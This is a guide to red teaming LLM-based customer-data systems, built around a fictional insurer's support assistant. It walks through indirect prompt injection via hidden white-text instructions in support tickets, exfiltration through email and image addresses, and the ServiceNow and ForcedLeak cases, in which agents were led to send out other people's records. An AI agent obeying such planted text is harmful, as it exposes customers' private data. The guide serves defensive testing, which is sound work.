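# Ethical hacking and red teaming of customer-data systems that use generative AI

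## Security testing, customer data and what language models change

Ethical hacking means attacking a computer system with its owner's permission to find and fix its weaknesses. The practice is older than the web. *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002) looks back on an assessment of Multics, an early time-sharing operating system, that found significant vulnerabilities even though Multics was more secure than its contemporaries. A common target today is the customer-data system, which stores or processes records about identifiable customers. Examples include sales databases and support desks. Companies now connect many of these systems to a large language model (LLM), which produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). The connection gives attackers new ways to reach the records and testers new attacks to try.

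Much of this work consists of penetration testing, an authorised, time-limited attempt to find and exploit weaknesses in a defined system. The UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *CHECK penetration testing*, compares it to a medical check-up that finds high blood pressure while a doctor can still treat it. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *penetration testing*, most tests involve looking for combinations of vulnerabilities that together give more access than any one of them would.

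A red-team exercise is an authorised attack that pursues a goal, such as obtaining customer records, by any route the rules allow. NIST defines a *red team exercise* as an attempt to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes under realistic conditions. The NIST control on such exercises, which ATO Pathways reproduces, covers attacks on hardware and software as well as attacks through employees, such as telephoning them or looking over someone's shoulder.

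### An insurer with 200,000 customers

A fictional insurer keeps the names, addresses, policies and claims of 200,000 customers in a database behind a staff website and a customer portal. A conventional penetration test might start with the logins, where the tester tries to guess a password, abuse the reset form or reuse an old session. To check permissions, the tester logs in as one customer and changes a number in a web address to see whether another customer's policy appears. The tester also scans the network for a database port or a forgotten backup that anyone on the internet can reach. Finally, the tester types fragments of database code into search boxes and forms to see whether the server executes them. If it does, the system is vulnerable to SQL injection, which is named after the language programs use to query databases.

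Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) observe in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, a position paper mostly from Carnegie Mellon University, that such flaws tend to come from isolated mistakes, as when a developer forgets to clean the input or misconfigures the access controls. A small change to the code often repairs them, and the tester can repeat the attack the next day to check the repair.

Now the insurer adds a support assistant built on an LLM. The assistant searches past support tickets for similar cases, looks up customer records and sends email. The insurer started with a general-purpose model and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on old support conversations so that its answers would sound like those of the insurer's own staff.

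### Where customer data enters and leaves

Suppose a customer asks why her claim for a burst pipe is taking so long. The insurer's software assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives for one answer. It starts with the system prompt, a set of fixed instructions that covers the tone, the rules and the available tools, and then adds her message. Next, in a step called retrieval, it searches the store of past tickets and adds the passages it finds. The search usually compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that lie close together when two texts have similar meanings, so the tickets it finds may well belong to other people with burst pipes.

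The model may next call a tool, which is a function such as looking up a customer or sending an email. The model only writes the request; ordinary software carries it out and adds the result, in this case her address and claim history, to the context. An LLM system that chooses and carries out several steps with tools is called an agent. Some services also have a memory, which stores notes from one session and adds them to the context of later ones. By the time the customer reads her answer, the context may hold her own file and pieces of several strangers' files. The model's weights, which are the numbers set during training, may also hold fragments of old conversations.

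| Part of the service | Customer data that enters | How it can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed instructions | None, unless a developer pastes in real cases as examples | A user gets the model to repeat them |
| Context | The customer's messages and everything that retrieval, tools and memory add | The answer on screen, the logs, the company that hosts the model |
| Retrieval | Past tickets from many customers | Another customer's answer, a copy of the ticket store or its embeddings |
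| Tools | Fields from customer records | An email, or a request to an outside service |
| Memory, if the insurer switches it on | Notes from earlier sessions | A later session, possibly with a different person |
| Fine-tuned model | Old support conversations | Passages that the model reproduces, or a stolen copy of the weights |

An exfiltration channel is any route by which data can leave the system, and some are easy to overlook. If the model writes an image address that contains a policy number, the customer's browser sends that number to whoever runs the image server when it loads the image. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a guide from a company that sells testing software, also lists logs, tool-call arguments and response times as exfiltration channels.

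Outsiders may also be able to read the fixed instructions. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* describes these instructions as part of the hidden context, along with tool descriptions and policy text that are not shown to the user. Developers sometimes leave passwords or access tokens in this context. The article reports advice to assume that an outsider will eventually read it, and never to make it the only control on who may do what.

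### Why a conventional test misses some failures

A web form that rejects a malicious entry will keep rejecting it unless someone changes the code. An LLM usually picks each token with some randomness, so the assistant can refuse a request and later grant an identical one. If an attack works once in fifty attempts, a single test run will miss it 98% of the time. *AI security testing*, a guide from the OWASP AI Exchange, therefore tells testers to run each attack several times and report a rate instead of a pass or a fail. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit that publishes free security guidance. The guide also warns that resistance to a single message does not predict resistance over a whole conversation, since a rule that holds on the first turn may fail by the tenth.

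An attack can also be written in ordinary language. A conventional scanner tries inputs that have a special meaning to a machine, such as a stray quotation mark or a script tag. But a message that gets the insurer's assistant to reveal another customer's claim might be a polite paragraph of English that contains nothing a scanner would flag. Blocking known phrases helps little, because an attacker can keep rewording the request.

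When an attack succeeds, the tester may be unable to say why. Sinha and colleagues list this opacity among the properties that distinguish AI from most traditional software, whose source code a person can read. It makes repair uncertain for the insurer, because a developer who rewrites the fixed instructions after a failed test cannot point to a line of code that removes the vulnerability.

### The comparison with SQL injection

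All of this would matter less if the model could reliably tell the insurer's instructions from a stranger's text, but David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, thinks it cannot. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, his post of December 2025, challenges a comparison that people with web security experience naturally make. In SQL injection, an attacker supplies data that the database executes as an instruction. In prompt injection, text makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. He gives the example of a recruiter who asks an LLM to score CVs, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate.

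Parameterised queries remove the cause of injection attacks on databases by keeping instructions and data separate. The program sends the command with blanks in it and supplies the values separately, so the database engine can never read a value as a command, whatever the attacker types. An LLM has no equivalent, because it processes its whole context in the same way, as a sequence of tokens from which to predict the next. Developers can train a model to give priority to their instructions, mark untrusted passages, or add a detector for suspicious text. David C regards all three as attempts to add a distinction that the underlying technology does not make.

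David C proposes a different comparison, with the "confused deputy", an older name for a flaw in which an attacker with few privileges gets a program with many privileges to make a request on the attacker's behalf. The insurer's assistant fits the description because it can look up any customer, while the person typing to it should see only one. Programmers can repair a classical confused deputy, but he calls the LLM an "inherently confusable deputy" and argues that an organisation has to manage the remaining risk or, if it cannot tolerate that risk, consider whether an LLM suits the job. The worst case to plan for is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools, which at the insurer means searching 200,000 records and sending email from the company's address.

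David C bases this argument on how the models work and gives no figures for how often attacks succeed. He also hedges, writing that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. If he is right, no one can guarantee that a model will resist every attack, but it might still resist 999 attempts in 1,000, or hardly any. The insurer can find out which kind of model it has bought only by testing it. The argument also doesn't address how much the ordinary software around the model can prevent, and he would put most of the design effort there. His worry about the near future comes from the history of SQL injection. Those attacks peaked around 2010, after websites everywhere had come to depend on databases and few had protected them, and it took a decade of breaches to bring better defaults.

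### Four threats and their places in the OWASP list

OWASP (2026) published the current edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications in August. The first five risks, in order, are prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency (more functions, permissions or autonomy than the job needs), supply chain risks, and data and model poisoning. The other five are unbounded consumption (use of the model without adequate limits), misinformation, hidden context exposure, vector and embedding weaknesses, and improper output handling (software using the model's text without checking it). Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement. For this one, ReversingLabs reported, the project also gathered 7,714 incidents from public databases and found 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify. According to Respan, the incident data made up a quarter of the weighting and the practitioners'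 vote made up the rest.

Prompt injection, first in the list, is direct if the attacker types it to the model and indirect if it arrives in other content. The indirect kind is more of a problem for the insurer. Someone could file a support ticket with instructions buried in it, and retrieval could later bring that ticket into another customer's conversation, where the assistant has that customer's record open and can send email. Although prompt injection ranks first, Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not make the top ten by raw incident count. OWASP's explanation is that companies work hard to prevent it, so fewer clear cases reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if criminals still found easier ways in, and the count alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

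Data poisoning means planting content in training data, document stores or agent memory to change a system's behaviour. OWASP ranks data and model poisoning fifth. A poisoned document doesn't need to contain an instruction. A false ticket saying that the insurer pays a certain kind of claim without checks could mislead the assistant if retrieval returns it as a precedent. This kind of poisoning also relates to OWASP's ninth entry, vector and embedding weaknesses, which includes manipulating search results. Poisoned training data can leave a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. A model with a backdoor may pass every routine test because no tester happens to send the trigger.

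Model stealing is copying a model's weights or behaviour without permission, by theft or by querying it. OWASP's 2023 list had a separate entry for model theft. OWASP has since moved it into unbounded consumption, now sixth on the list, reasoning that copying by query depends on a service that lets one user make too many queries. *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* explains that an attacker can collect enough answers to reconstruct part of the model, or use the answers to train a different model that behaves like the original. Stolen weights can harm customers as well as the owner's business. If the insurer's fine-tuned model has retained passages from old conversations, anyone with a copy can search for them without a rate limit or anyone monitoring the queries.

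Training-data leakage depends on memorisation, a model's ability to reproduce specific passages of its training data. The insurer's old conversations will contain telephone numbers, diagnoses and complaints about neighbours, and a customer with no right to see them might get them from the assistant by asking. OWASP includes this risk in its second-ranked entry, sensitive information disclosure, which covers confidential data that reaches any unauthorised channel, including material that users typed in by accident. Infosecurity Magazine reports that practitioners' views closely match the incident record for this risk, but not for prompt injection.

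### A new discipline or a branch of an old one

AI red teams and cyber red teams have mostly worked separately, and they disagree about whether that is a good thing. Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red teaming is a branch of cyber red teaming and should join it. They point out that real attackers take the easiest way in, whether the weakness is in the model or in the software around it. Cyber red teams already have what AI red teaming lacks, including written rules of engagement, realistic profiles of likely attackers, maintained tools and agreed procedures for disclosing a flaw to everyone it affects. They have also expanded to cover the internet, cloud services and connected devices without splitting into separate professions.

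Their main evidence is a comparison of 99 papers on AI red teaming with 69 on cyber red teaming. All the AI papers reported an attack on an AI component, and none of the cyber papers did. But none of the AI papers reported the preliminary stages of a normal engagement, such as agreeing the scope with the client and scanning for weak points. Part of that contrast probably comes from how the papers were sorted, since a paper counts as AI red teaming because it attacks a model. Published papers also may not reflect commercial tests, because clients often keep the results private.

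Advocates of a separate discipline argue that AI systems differ in kind from conventional software. They have proposed dedicated centres for reporting AI vulnerabilities and separate bounty schemes with their own rules, and they fear that applying existing security practices would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. The NCSC's argument might seem to support them, because a flaw that nobody can fully repair does not suit a profession built on finding and patching flaws. Sinha and colleagues reply that security already deals with such flaws. Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors, has no general fix, and neither does the protocol that the internet's networks use to exchange routes. Defenders patch known exploits, make attacks harder and add further layers of protection.

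One case they cite supports their argument less clearly than they suggest. Researchers found a way to extract training data from OpenAI's models and told the company, which patched the vulnerability, but Google later released models with the same one. This shows that companies need to coordinate better, but a separate reporting centre for AI could in principle help them do that just as well as a shared one.

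The case for separating AI red teaming from security testing is strongest when the harm has little to do with security, for example when a chatbot gives dangerous advice to someone in distress. Sinha and colleagues themselves recommend calling in psychologists for such work. But the insurer is concerned about records reaching people who should not have them, and security teams have always dealt with such losses of confidentiality. Guidance for testers has also moved towards combining the skills. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) covers infrastructure and runtime behaviour as well as the model. The OWASP AI Exchange treats AI security testing as a separate subject but recommends running it together with conventional tests. It adds that many failures in retrieval systems come from faulty configuration, such as a search index that ignores the permissions on the original documents. A tester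 who only typed prompts into the insurer's chat window could easily miss that fault.

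## Planning a test and setting its limits

What the testers and the insurer agree beforehand determines whether anyone checks the insurer's search index for that fault. The goal "protect customer data" is hard to test because it doesn't define failure. To make it testable, the team specifies an attacker, the access that attacker starts with and the result that counts as success. For example, the goal could be "an outsider with an ordinary customer login obtains one record belonging to another customer". One record is enough to prove that a route exists, so the tester doesn't need to collect thousands more.

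The team also has to decide what counts as a record. A stranger's name next to a claim clearly does, but it is less clear whether to count a response that only confirms someone is a customer, or one that gives a policy number without a name. If the insurer waits until it has seen the results to decide such cases, it will be tempted to rule in its own favour. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) advises testers to set clear criteria for success and to decide how many times they will repeat each attack.

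Test goals are more useful when they focus on records and actions more than on what the model can be talked into saying. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) quotes the leaders of the OWASP project, who want developers to build systems in which, "when the model is fooled, and it will be, nothing important breaks". A tester who gets the insurer's assistant to write a rude poem has fooled the model without breaking anything important, but should still record the result. The Japan AI Safety Institute points out that a flaw with no direct victim, such as one that exposes a system's inner workings, can help an attacker carry out a worse attack.

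The team can't try every sentence a customer might type, so it has to choose which ones to test. The institute suggests asking people who know the business. A claims handler at the insurer would know that revealing a home address is a minor matter for most customers but dangerous for a customer hiding from a violent partner.

### The insurer's plan

The OWASP AI Exchange recommends that testers first list the agent's tools, data sources and trust boundaries, and every route by which outside text can enter. A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parts of a system that deserve different levels of trust. The insurer has one wherever a stranger's ticket enters the agent's context alongside the company's own instructions.

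The insurer's assets are the customer records, the ticket store, the fine-tuned model and the power to send email from the company's address. Its plan might contain these goals:

| Goal for the tester | Attacker and entry point | Trust boundary | Exfiltration channel to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain one record belonging to another customer | A customer, through the chat window | Between one customer's session and everyone else's records | The answer on screen |
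| Make the assistant send a record to an outside address | Anyone who can file a ticket | Between ticket text and the tools | Email, image addresses |
| Change what the assistant tells later customers about claims | Anyone who can file a ticket | Between new tickets and those the assistant relies on as precedents | None: the harm is a false answer |
| Recover a passage from old support conversations | A customer, through the chat window | Between the training data and the public | The answer on screen |
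| Copy the fine-tuned model | A customer who sends many queries, or an intruder in the hosting account | Between the model and its users | Ordinary answers in bulk, a download of the weights |
| Read files outside one's own caseload | A support employee, through the staff website | Between one employee's cases and the whole database | Search results, exports, logs |

The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications covers only part of this. The project's leaders treat the model as one component of an application, and Help Net Security reports that they refer readers to a separate OWASP list for agents once a model has tools and memory and can affect other systems. The insurer's assistant already has tools, so its testers need both lists.

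The plan should also set the minimum coverage: which parts the team will test, how deeply and with how many attacks. The AI Exchange says testers should report whatever they left out as a finding in its own right. It also recommends checking that each control works under normal conditions before anyone attacks it. If the customer lookup already returns another customer's file in response to a plain request, testers who get the same file with a clever attack can't tell whether the attack made any difference.

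Many companies will hire an outside team for this. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* (2026) summarises OWASP's criteria for choosing one. Warning signs include stock jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) sold as original work, promises of complete coverage, and testing that checks the model's answers but not its tool calls. OWASP separates tool-using agents from simple chatbots and makes testing across sessions a basic requirement for agents, since many of them have a memory. A firm with a good record on chatbots may therefore be the wrong choice for the insurer.

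### The eight phases of OWASP's manual

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) divides a project into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. OWASP's page for the manual is dated 20 October 2026. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the draft, summarised the public-comment draft on 1 July, so its account of the phases may differ in detail from the published version.

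In the planning phase, the team defines its objectives, brings together people with the right skills and sets the rules of engagement, the written limits on what testers may do. During reconnaissance, the testers gather information about the target. They may be able to infer which family of models the insurer uses from how the assistant refuses unsafe requests. They then map the data flows, the safeguards and every point where someone can reach or influence the system. They compare this map with published lists of threats to produce a test plan. At the insurer, the testers should notice at this stage that the public can write to the ticket store that the assistant searches.

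In the exploitation phase, testers carry out attacks such as prompt injection, data poisoning, model stealing and instructions hidden in images or audio. In the persistence phase, they check whether a successful attack lasts beyond a single chat, for example by corrupting the agent's memory, and whether they can push the system into actions it should not take. They would report a planted ticket that still misleads customers a week later. During the impact assessment, they determine which data the attack exposed, how far the damage could spread and how severe it is.

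According to NeuralTrust, the draft called for measurements in the reporting phase that others can reproduce after the model changes. In remediation, the team pairs each confirmed attack with a way to detect it. The team also keeps the attack as a regression test, rerunning it after every change to check that it still fails.

The *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* of January 2025 is organised differently, by part of the system: the model, the implementation (prompts, filters and other safeguards), the surrounding infrastructure, and behaviour at runtime, when people and other software interact with the service. OWASP described it as a "high-level, introductory primer" and promised more practical papers later. The guide's quick-start list begins and ends much as the manual does, with defining objectives and retesting after repairs, but it covers the steps in between in less detail. It treats persistence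 and privilege escalation mainly as stages that AI testing inherits from conventional red teaming, whereas the manual gives them a phase of their own.

That change suits a system like the insurer's, where planted text can remain in a ticket store until the right customer uses the system. The older guide is still useful as a checklist, and OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* page lists it alongside the manual. A team could take its timetable from the manual and use the guide's four areas to make sure the exploitation phase includes more than typing prompts.

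### Four layers of an agent

For penetration tests of agents, the AI Exchange divides the target more finely, into four layers. The first is the model's reasoning, where the tester tries to inject instructions or replace the agent's goal. The second is tool execution, where the tester tries to call tools without permission, alter the values passed to them or get past the checks on those values. The third is infrastructure, which contains the gateway that receives requests, the passwords and keys, and the logs. Testers can check whether an agent under attack can suppress or change the record of its actions. The fourth is communication between agents, where an attacker might tamper with a message or impersonate another agent.

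If a tester persuades the insurer's assistant to request another customer's file, the reasoning layer has failed. If the lookup tool then checks which customer is logged in and refuses the request, the tool layer has worked and no data has been released. A tester who saw only the apology on screen might think the model had refused, and the insurer might then loosen the tool's check, believing the model would block such requests. To avoid this confusion, the AI Exchange recommends also sending requests directly to the tool's access controls, bypassing the model.

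The insurer has only one agent, so the communication layer is empty for now. The report should record this because it will change once the company adds a second agent to settle small claims and lets the two exchange messages.

### How much the tester knows

In an outsider test, usually called a "black-box" test, the insurer gives the tester a customer login but no inside knowledge of the system. This is the most direct way to find out what a determined customer could do and whether the company's monitoring would detect it. Its weakness is that a tester with two weeks may spend most of them learning what tools the assistant has, while a criminal can take six months.

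In a partial-knowledge or "grey-box" test, the insurer might give the tester the fixed instructions and the tool descriptions. The test loses little realism, since OWASP advises assuming that outsiders will eventually discover them. A full-knowledge or "white-box" test adds source code, permission settings and direct access to the search index. The tester can then see that the index does not enforce permissions, without having to get the model to reveal another person's ticket.

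Even a full-knowledge test may not include access to the model's internals. The Japan AI Safety Institute notes that the kinds of test available depend on whether an organisation runs its own model, fine-tunes someone else's or calls one over the internet. If an outside provider hosts the insurer's model and does not share its weights, a tester with every password the insurer owns will still have to treat the model as an outsider would.

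A full-knowledge test can also turn up weaknesses that no real attacker could reach. For evasion attacks, in which someone alters an input so that a model gets it wrong, the AI Exchange allows testers to skip the full-knowledge test if attackers are unlikely to obtain the model's parameters. But its invented example of a system that estimates a horse's age from a photograph shows how testing only as an outsider can miss a serious weakness. The tester first attacks the system as an outsider and finds nothing that is both practical and harmful. The tester then trains a substitute model on a database of horse pictures, attacks the substitute with full knowledge and tries the resulting images on the original. Several work, and one would cause unacceptable harm, so the system fails the test.

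The example concerns images, and an attack on one language model may not work as well on another. It still shows that testers can't reliably judge an attacker's skill from the label "outsider". The AI Exchange advises testers to keep searching for as long as the relevant attacker would be able and willing to. For the insurer, that could mean spending an evening simulating a nosy neighbour and several weeks simulating a fraud gang.

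With a limited budget, the insurer would probably do best to start with testers who have partial or full knowledge of the system, because they find faults faster, and then ask a tester without that knowledge to try to reach the worst faults.

### Invented customers and canaries

The customer records that testers try to steal should be synthetic. They should have the same fields as real records and be just as untidy, with long complaints, misspelt streets and medical details in the wrong box. Changing the names in real files is a poor substitute, because the details of an unusual claim can identify the person who made it. An invented telephone number may belong to somebody, so numbers should come from a range that the telecoms regulator reserves for fiction, and test emails should go only to addresses that the testers control.

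Some of these records can serve as canaries. A canary is a unique invented record, planted so that its appearance elsewhere proves a leak. The insurer could put one invented policyholder in the customer database, a different one in the ticket store and a third in the fine-tuning data before training begins. If the ticket-store policyholder turns up in an answer, the team knows the leak started in the ticket store.

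Canaries also help testers distinguish real leaks from invented answers. In one of the AI Exchange's examples, the tester asks for a person's phone number and an automatic check looks for any series of digits in the reply. That check would raise a false alarm if the model made up a number, as language models often do. A canary's number exists in only one place, so a match of sufficient length is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The absence of a match is weaker evidence that nothing leaked. The model might translate the record, spell out the digits or describe the customer without naming her, and a search for the exact text would miss all of these. The absence of a match also doesn't show whether nearby records that the tester never reached are protected.

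If the insurer rents its support desk from a software company, it is a tenant, one of the customer organisations whose data must be kept separate on a shared service. SC Media reports OWASP's warning that attackers on such services may be able to infer information about other tenants' documents even when login controls are in place. If the software company agrees, the testers can open accounts for two fictitious companies, fill both with synthetic customers and try to reach one account's data from the other, so that a successful attack exposes no real customer's data.

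Real records may still appear, since the test is meant to find routes to them. The plan should tell the tester to stop at the first one, keep only enough evidence to prove the finding, and call a named person at the insurer. The tester should not paste the record into another AI service to identify it, or retrieve a second one to strengthen the report. The insurer's privacy staff, who may have legal duties to customers and regulators, then decide what to do. The Japan AI Safety Institute makes confirming the chain of escalation one of five steps to complete before anyone designs an attack.

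### Staging and production

Companies usually try out changes in a staging environment, a near-copy of the live service (production). Attacking staging is safer, but the results are informative only if it behaves like production. The AI Exchange tells testers to use the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as production, and to send attacks through the application's normal entry point so that the same filters apply.

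Small differences between staging and production can cause false alarms or, more worryingly, hide real weaknesses. If the insurer switches off a filter in staging to save money, the testers will report attacks that would fail against the real service. A staging assistant whose lookup tool can see only ten invented customers may pass every test because it has hardly anything to leak, while the production version has administrator access to 200,000 records. The testers should also record the exact model version with each result. If the insurer requests a hosted model by a general name and the provider moves that name to a newer version, last month's results describe a model that is no longer in use.

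Some checks only make sense in production, such as whether the live permissions match the documented ones. Testers can run those from synthetic customers' accounts. Attacks that involve planting text belong in staging or a test tenant, because a hostile ticket in the live store could soon come up in a real customer's conversation. Cleaning up afterwards takes some care, because a deleted ticket may survive in the search index or a cache.

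### Permission and the law

Testers need written permission from someone authorized to give it on the system owner's behalf. The document should list the systems, accounts and dates in scope. The rules of engagement specify which techniques are allowed, who can stop the test, how the testers store evidence and when they delete it. An insurer, for example, might permit attacks on its AI assistant but rule out phone calls to its staff and floods of traffic that would take its portal down. Automated tools may go outside the scope despite written rules, so the team should also block their network access to everything outside the test.

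The insurer can only give permission for what it controls. The model may run on a provider's computers, the support desk may belong to a software company, and a third firm may deliver the email, each under its own terms. A model provider may forbid attempts to get round its safeguards, or may allow them only with prior approval. Its automatic monitoring may mistake a hired tester for a criminal, and if the provider closes the insurer's account, the assistant stops working for customers. The insurer should get the provider's consent before the test begins and run the attacks from a separate account.

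Without authorisation, the same acts may be crimes. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to use a computer to gain access to programs or data knowing that the access is unauthorised, and Parliament passed it without a specific defence for well-meant security research. Liability under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also depends on authorisation, and the Act allows some victims to sue. Either law can be awkward to apply to a chatbot, because a member of the public has permission to type into the insurer's chat window and may receive a stranger's file in reply to an ordinary sentence. Someone who receives one file this way looks innocent, but they are in a much weaker legal position if they then repeat the sentence with different names.

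In 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for security research done in good faith. The policy does not prevent private lawsuits and has no force in other countries. It covers work to find and fix security flaws, so it fits a researcher looking for leaked customer records better than one testing whether a chatbot gives biased advice.

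Companies can protect researchers by offering a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against those who follow published rules. The wording matters in AI research because a provider that promises not to sue may still suspend a researcher's account, which can end a project just as effectively. A safe harbour from the insurer would also not bind its model provider.

Many companies attach such a promise to a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws. The terms may cover the theft of a record but exclude jailbreaks, so a researcher needs to read them before starting and keep a dated copy in case they change. If the insurer opens a bounty for its assistant, it invites strangers to attack a service that holds real customers' files. It should therefore give them accounts in a test tenant and pay as much for a canary as for a real record.

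## Testing for prompt injection

An outsider hoping to collect that bounty would probably try prompt injection first, because it requires only a way to send text to the assistant. Customers can do this through the insurer's chat window, and anyone can do it by filing a support ticket.

### Four steps from a message to a theft

In a direct attack, a customer logs in and types a message claiming to be a claims supervisor who needs the file on someone else's policy. The message enters the model's context, and if the model complies, it retrieves the file through the customer lookup and repeats it in the answer on her screen, which is the exfiltration channel.

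An indirect attack goes through the same steps, but the attacker is absent for most of them. A fraudster files a ticket about a burst pipe and hides instructions in it. Weeks later, another customer asks about her own burst pipe, and retrieval adds the fraudster's ticket to the context. If the model follows the hidden instructions, it looks up her record and sends it to an address the fraudster chose, while she may see an ordinary answer about her claim.

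Each step depends on the one before, so the chance of a theft is a product:

*chance of theft = chance that the text enters the context × chance that the model then acts on it × chance that a tool then returns the data × chance that the data then gets out*

Suppose retrieval picks up the ticket in 40% of conversations about burst pipes, the model follows the instructions in it in 15% of those, and the last two steps always succeed. The theft then succeeds in 6% of all conversations about burst pipes. If the insurer changes the email tool so that it sends only to the address on the customer's file, the last step always fails and the theft rate falls to zero, however often the model follows the instructions.

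Developers can lower the second factor but can't count on removing it, because a model processes instructions and data as one sequence of tokens. The other factors depend mostly on ordinary software, which can enforce a rule every time. But a factor only falls to zero if the rules cover every route. If an insurer restricts email but not image addresses, data can still leak through those addresses.

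The best step to block depends on who is logged in. In the direct attack, the attacker is logged in, so a lookup tool that checks the login will refuse to return someone else's file. In the indirect attack, the victim is logged in, so the tool correctly returns her own record and the permission check doesn't protect her. Her data is safe only if something stops the hostile text from entering the system or the record from leaving it. A tester who tried only direct attacks could see the tool refuse them all and pass an assistant that would email customers' files to a stranger.

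A planted ticket also has many chances to work. If it works in 1% of the conversations that could trigger it, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that it works at least once in 100 such conversations is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

### A hostile ticket, from form to mailbox

The OWASP AI Exchange has a step-by-step procedure for testing for prompt injection. Testers start with a set of known attacks from a public collection or an attack tool. They check that the set covers the main strategies, such as overriding the model's instructions, confusing it about who is speaking, and encoding text so that filters miss it. They remove any attack whose success the system's owner would tolerate, but keep it on file in case the owner becomes less tolerant.

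Public collections contain generic attacks, so the team next tailors them to this insurer. It considers which data would cause harm if leaked, which answers would be unacceptable in this business (OWASP's example is a car dealer's chatbot that quotes prices) and which actions an attacker could abuse. At the insurer, the email tool is the obvious candidate for abuse. A tester writes a believable ticket about a burst pipe and adds instructions to email the current customer's record to a mailbox that the testers control. The instructions are in white text on a white background, so a claims handler skimming the ticket would not see them.

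Each attack then gets a detector, an automatic check on whether it worked. In one OWASP example, a support ticket contains a hidden request for a database password, and the detector looks for a call to the password tool followed by any action that sends data outside. OWASP considers checking what the system did generally more effective than scanning what the model wrote. The insurer's team could use the search log to see whether the ticket reached the context, the tool log to see what the model requested, and the testers' mailbox to see whether an invented customer's details arrived. Some harms have no pattern to search for, so a person or a second model has to judge the answer, for example when the assistant wrongly promises to pay a claim.

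Testers should submit the ticket as a real customer would, through the public form in staging, and let the usual software index it. They then log in as an invented customer and ask about a burst pipe. If they pasted the ticket's text straight into the prompt, they might report an attack that retrieval would never deliver. The AI Exchange recommends confirming that the search returns the planted document before testing whether the model obeys it. It also recommends hiding attacks in documents that match the question less well, because search software sometimes reorders its results and brings up unexpected passages.

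Next the team varies the wording, encoding and formatting, mainly to see whether the filters detect anything beyond the original phrasing. OWASP gives little weight to passing this test. Tools that generate variations are widely available, so a filter that blocks a few of them deters only attackers who make no effort.

Then come the repeats. Suppose the insurer's team holds 200 conversations with the ticket in place and counts how far each attack gets:

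| Step | Invented result |
|---|---|
| The ticket enters the context | 80 of 200 conversations |
| The model requests an email to the outside address | 12 of those 80 |
| The customer's record is available to put in the email | 12 of those 12 |
| The testers' mailbox receives the record | 12 of those 12 |

The attack success rate is 12 in 200, the same 6% as before, and the table shows where the insurer can intervene. After the insurer restricts the email tool, a rerun should leave the last row at zero. The testers then rewrite the ticket to ask for an image address instead of an email. If records now appear in the testers' web server log, data can still leak through image addresses even though the email channel is closed.

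The team weighs the severity of each successful attack against how likely someone is to attempt it. OWASP tells testers to assume that attackers already know the attacks, so the likelihood is high for anything a person can type into the chat window. The likelihood of an indirect attack depends on whether someone could plant the text unnoticed, which at the insurer takes a web form and a few minutes. A successful attack that sets off an alarm may still be acceptable if staff can respond in time, but an alarm ten minutes after a stolen record has been emailed out is too late. OWASP also warns against dismissing a severe outcome because it came up rarely.

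The team should run ordinary requests through the same set-up. A customer who asks the assistant to email her a copy of her own claim should still get it, without setting off the detectors. The insurer could block every injection by switching off the email tool, but that would make the assistant less useful.

Aaron Costello of AppOmni, a company that tests the security of business software, tried an attack much like the insurer's ticket on ServiceNow, a platform that many companies use for support desks. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* describes how he added a line to a support ticket asking any AI agent that read it to email him data from someone else's ticket. The agent that read the ticket couldn't do this alone, so it called on other agents that could read customer records and send email, and together they carried out the request.

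ServiceNow told Costello that the system was working as designed. The company updated its documentation and emailed customers about the risk, but left the agents' ability to call on one another switched on by default. Costello thinks customers should have to switch it on themselves. He concedes that the only real fix he can see, having a person approve each step, would defeat much of the purpose of automation. A company in the insurer's position can't assume that its supplier will treat such a result as a flaw, so it has to use its own test to decide whether it is one.

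### ForcedLeak

The best-documented attacks of this kind on a customer database involve Salesforce, whose software many companies use to track customers and sales prospects. Companies use its Agentforce platform to build agents that work on those records. Its Web-to-Lead feature puts a form on a company's public website and saves whatever a visitor types as a new sales lead.

Researchers at Noma Security found a flaw, which they named ForcedLeak, that let text in a Web-to-Lead form make an Agentforce agent send out other people's data. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Noma told Salesforce about the flaw on 28 July 2025 and that it scored 9.4 out of 10 on CVSS, the usual scale for severity. It affected organisations that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead switched on. The attacker needed no account, but an employee had to ask the agent to process the lead, which was the agent's intended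 use.

According to Dataconomy (2025), Noma's researchers started with a harmless question. They asked the agent what colour red and yellow make, and it answered "Orange". This showed that the agent would handle requests unrelated to sales, so it was worth trying other such requests. The insurer's testers could make the same check in a minute.

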